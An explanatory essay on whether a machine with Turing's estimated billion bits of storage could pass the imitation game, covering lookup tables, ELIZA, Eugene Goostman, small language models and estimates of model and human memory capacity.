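Block roughly estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations. He took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences per conversation, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations. He replied that his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible. That is reasonable for a philosophical argument, but it doesn't help show whether a machine with limited storage could play the game.

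A lookup table could not cover even a very short game. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, because so much of it is predictable. Sixty words from the interrogator therefore carry about 300 bits, and the table needs an entry for each of the 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, things the interrogator might say. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10^80.

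Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long such a machine could last. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute, which is 16.7 bits a second, so that:

seconds of conversation = log2(bits of storage) ÷ 16.7

Because the length of conversation a store can cover grows with the logarithm of its size, doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds. Shieber first imagined a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across. It could cover 37 seconds of conversation. But replies from the far side would take billions of years to arrive, and allowing for the speed of light lowered the limit to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds.

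By the same formula, 10^9 bits would last 1.8 seconds, or six words. Typing is slower than speech, which would make all these times longer, but the machine would still run out after the same number of words. So a machine that plays for five minutes has to work out its replies from something much more compact than a full table.

A partial table is more promising, because real interrogators do not choose their questions at random. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in most of their games, so a table of replies to common remarks would cover a far larger share of actual conversations than of possible ones. Shieber's 2006 paper argues that random questioning would expose such a table quickly. By his formula, a machine that can handle no more than half of all possible conversations would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than 75 out of 100 chosen at random.

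Block similarly suggested that a machine that only has to do as well as most people might get by with a few stored conversation trees and some tricks, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table in Block's argument must be exhaustive and not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether a table can think, but the tricks matter most for estimating storage, and programmers have used them since the 1960s.

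### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original was made to run again from a printout in his archives. The program and its supporting functions come to about 2,600 lines of code. Block describes ELIZA as 200 lines of BASIC, but he presumably meant one of its many imitations. The original ran on an IBM 7094, which had 32,768 36-bit words of memory for users' programs. ELIZA therefore used at most 1.2 × 10^6 bits of main memory, about 1/850 of Turing's figure and less than an eighth of the 10^7 bits he thought practicable in 1950.

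ELIZA looks for keywords, which its script ranks by importance. In Block's example, a user types that their father is afraid of everybody, and ELIZA asks about the father because "father" outranks "everybody". If the program finds no keyword, it may return to something the user said earlier. Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a psychiatrist can ask to hear about the San Francisco fishing fleet without seeming ignorant of it, a reason Lane and colleagues quote. The persona saves storage, because a therapist who only asks questions needs hardly any facts.

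Eugene Goostman, a chatbot by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and others, had a similar excuse for its ignorance because it posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa writing in a foreign language. In June 2014 it took part in a contest at the Royal Society in London with 30 judges, five machines and 150 tests. In each test, a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Goostman convinced ten of the judges that it was human, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The organisers announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a machine had passed the test for the first time.

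Goostman was very probably much smaller than 10^9 bits, though there seems to be no reliable published figure for its size. The Moscow Times' *Russian bot first ever to pass Turing test* (2014) reports Demchenko's explanation that such programs react to keywords and then search databases of possible answers. At eight bits per character, 10^9 bits hold about two million replies of 60 characters. To write that many between 2001, when the project began, and 2014, the team would have needed more than 400 a day, and Demchenko called the program a hobby for everyone involved.

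More storage might not have helped Goostman much either. Veselov told the broadcaster RFE/RL that adding to its knowledge was risky, because new patterns could overlap with old ones and make the whole program worse. In 2014 it still had Leonid Kuchma, who left office in 2005, as president of Ukraine.

The announcement drew a lot of criticism, mostly about the standard for passing. In the blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber objected that the judges were right almost 70 per cent of the time, when passing would require that they do no better than chance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, noted that Turing predicted a 30 per cent success rate but never made it the condition for passing. Aaronson also asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and it said that it couldn't choose right now.

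Shieber added that the judges had too little time. One judge estimated that they managed only four or five exchanges with each player, because the five minutes covered both conversations. This objection applies almost equally to Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, which also ran two conversations at once. Veselov conceded that many judges did not know how to ask tricky questions, but pointed out that Turing had specified an average interrogator.

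The result was also narrow. Goostman would have missed the 1950 threshold if it had fooled two fewer judges, and a program that fools one judge in five would fool ten or more out of 30 about 6 per cent of the time. The criterion for fooling a judge may also have been generous. In *Can machines think?* (2015), Warwick and Shah, two of the organisers, count judges as fooled if they could not say for certain which player was the machine, whereas Jones and Bergen made every interrogator choose.

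Even so, Goostman and ELIZA show how lenient the 1950 threshold is. Shieber thought ELIZA had arguably met Turing's prediction some 35 years early. Its 23 per cent win rate in Jones and Bergen's games suggests that he was slightly too generous, but a program with a thousandth of Turing's storage should not get near 30 per cent if the threshold is demanding. A machine can also win without convincing interrogators, because those who guess will be wrong half the time. ELIZA would score 23 per cent if 46 per cent of interrogators guessed and all the others were right.

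### Language models of Turing's size

A machine with 10^9 bits of storage could hold about 62 million parameters at 16-bit precision, 125 million at 8-bit or 250 million at 4-bit, with no room left for working memory. Google's Gemma 3 270M, released in August 2025, has 270 million parameters, which take up 1.08 × 10^9 bits at 4-bit precision, 8 per cent more than Turing's figure.

Google says in its announcement that the model follows general instructions well but is not meant for complex conversation. It recommends training the model further for narrow jobs such as sorting messages or extracting facts from documents. This is a bad sign for the imitation game, though the model was not designed to play it. About 170 million of its parameters represent its vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens, which covers many languages, and only about 100 million are left for everything else. A model that only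 had to chat in English could manage with a much smaller vocabulary and use the freed parameters for conversation. A developer could also train it only on small talk and a persona.

The closest thing to a test of small models with human judges used models much larger than 10^9 bits. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people into online chat rooms with language models. The four models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters. Each room had four participants, who talked for three minutes and then said which of the others were human. People were right 72 per cent of the time. An answer counted as right only if it named all the humans and nobody else, so guessing would be right one time in eight.

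The size of the model made no clear difference. People did best against the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 74 per cent, and worst against a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 64 per cent. The Alibaba model also made the most spelling mistakes of the four, nearly as many as people did. The models sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people, and their messages were on average more than three times as long. Better instructions could probably correct most of these habits without any extra storage.

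The study cannot show that model size doesn't matter. With 17 participants split between four models, it could detect only a very large effect, and 13 of the 17 worked in computing. The models differed in developer and prompt as well as size. The group chat format doesn't produce a win rate to compare with either threshold. Even at 4-bit precision, the smallest model takes up 28 × 10^9 bits, so the study provides no direct evidence about models of 10^9 bits.

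### How much do parameters hold?

Another approach is to ask how much information a model can store and whether that is enough for the game. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on biographies of imaginary people, with randomly generated details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the details were random, they knew how many bits of information the biographies contained and could work out how many a model had learned.

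Models of many sizes reached a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. Reducing the precision to 8 bits did not lower the capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured how much models can memorise by training them on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised them. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8. The estimate of 3.6 bits is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's result, but the two experiments used different material and training, and neither measured how much storage it takes to hold a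 conversation.

| Model | Parameters | Facts held, from Allen-Zhu and Li's rate | Random data held, from Morris and colleagues' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10^11 bits | 1.5 × 10^12 bits |
| 10^9 bits at 16-bit precision | 62.5 million | 1.3 × 10^8 bits | 2.3 × 10^8 bits |
| 10^9 bits at 8-bit precision | 125 million | 2.5 × 10^8 bits | not measured |
| 10^9 bits at 4-bit precision | 250 million | 1.8 × 10^8 bits | not measured |

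Turing's 10^9 bits, then, would hold the most facts at 8-bit precision, about 2.5 × 10^8 bits of them. At five bits a word, that is the information in 50 million words of English. A player would need some of that room for grammar, keeping track of the conversation and deciding what to say, but it would still have room for a great many facts about one imaginary person's life.

### How much does a person remember?

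Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an English speaker learns about 1.5 megabytes of information about the language, or 12.5 million bits. Their estimate assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words. Word meanings account for about 12 million bits, the sounds of the words for 400,000, their frequencies for 80,000, and grammar for only about 700. The estimate for meanings is the least certain, but even its upper limit of 40 million bits is 4% of Turing's 10^9. By these estimates, a machine with 10^9 bits could store a speaker's knowledge of English and have most of its storage left for other knowledge.

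The psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure everything else in 1986. He used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took memory tests, and he calculated how many bits they must have retained to score as they did. The answer was around two bits a second, for pictures as well as words. Over seventy years, at sixteen waking hours a day, this adds up to:

2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 × 10^9 bits

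People forget some of what they learn. Landauer also estimated the size of human memory from how much adults need to know to perform as they do. His results clustered around 10^9 bits.

Landauer's estimate is the best independent support for Turing's figure, because it starts from memory tests rather than the brain's capacity. It also includes memories of pictures, which Turing thought a machine could mostly do without. But it counts only what people remember, not the machinery that finds a memory and turns it into a reply. Turing's 10^9 bits have to cover both.

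Estimates of the brain's storage based on its physical structure are far higher than 10^9 bits. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, stores one byte, for a total of 8 × 10^14 bits. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus and found about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is 4.7 bits per synapse. With Moravec's number of synapses, that makes 4.7 × 10^14 bits.

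| Estimate | What it counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi | knowledge of one language | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Landauer | what a person remembers | about 10^9 |
| Bartol and colleagues, scaled up | distinguishable sizes of the brain's synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 |
| Moravec | one byte per synapse | 8 × 10^14 |

Landauer's and Moravec's estimates differ by a factor of 800,000 mainly because they counted different things. Moravec estimated how many states the hardware can be in, which is how Turing defined storage capacity. Landauer estimated how much information a person must have retained to do well on a memory test. Both could be right if the brain uses a huge number of synapses for each thing it remembers. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. If so, a machine with just enough storage for a person's memories might be poor at using them.

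Moravec also gives the size of the human genome, only a few billion bits, which favours a small machine. The inherited part of the brain's design cannot take more than that to describe, and much of the genome has nothing to do with conversation. This fits Turing's picture of a child's brain as a mostly blank notebook. However, a short description can produce something that needs a lot of storage to run, as when a brain grows from a genome.

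Language models need much less storage per bit remembered than Landauer's comparison suggests the brain does. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model would need 500 million parameters to hold everything Landauer thought a person remembers. At 8-bit precision, those parameters would take up 4 × 10^9 bits, four times Turing's estimate, but a five-minute conversation would draw on only part of what a person remembers.
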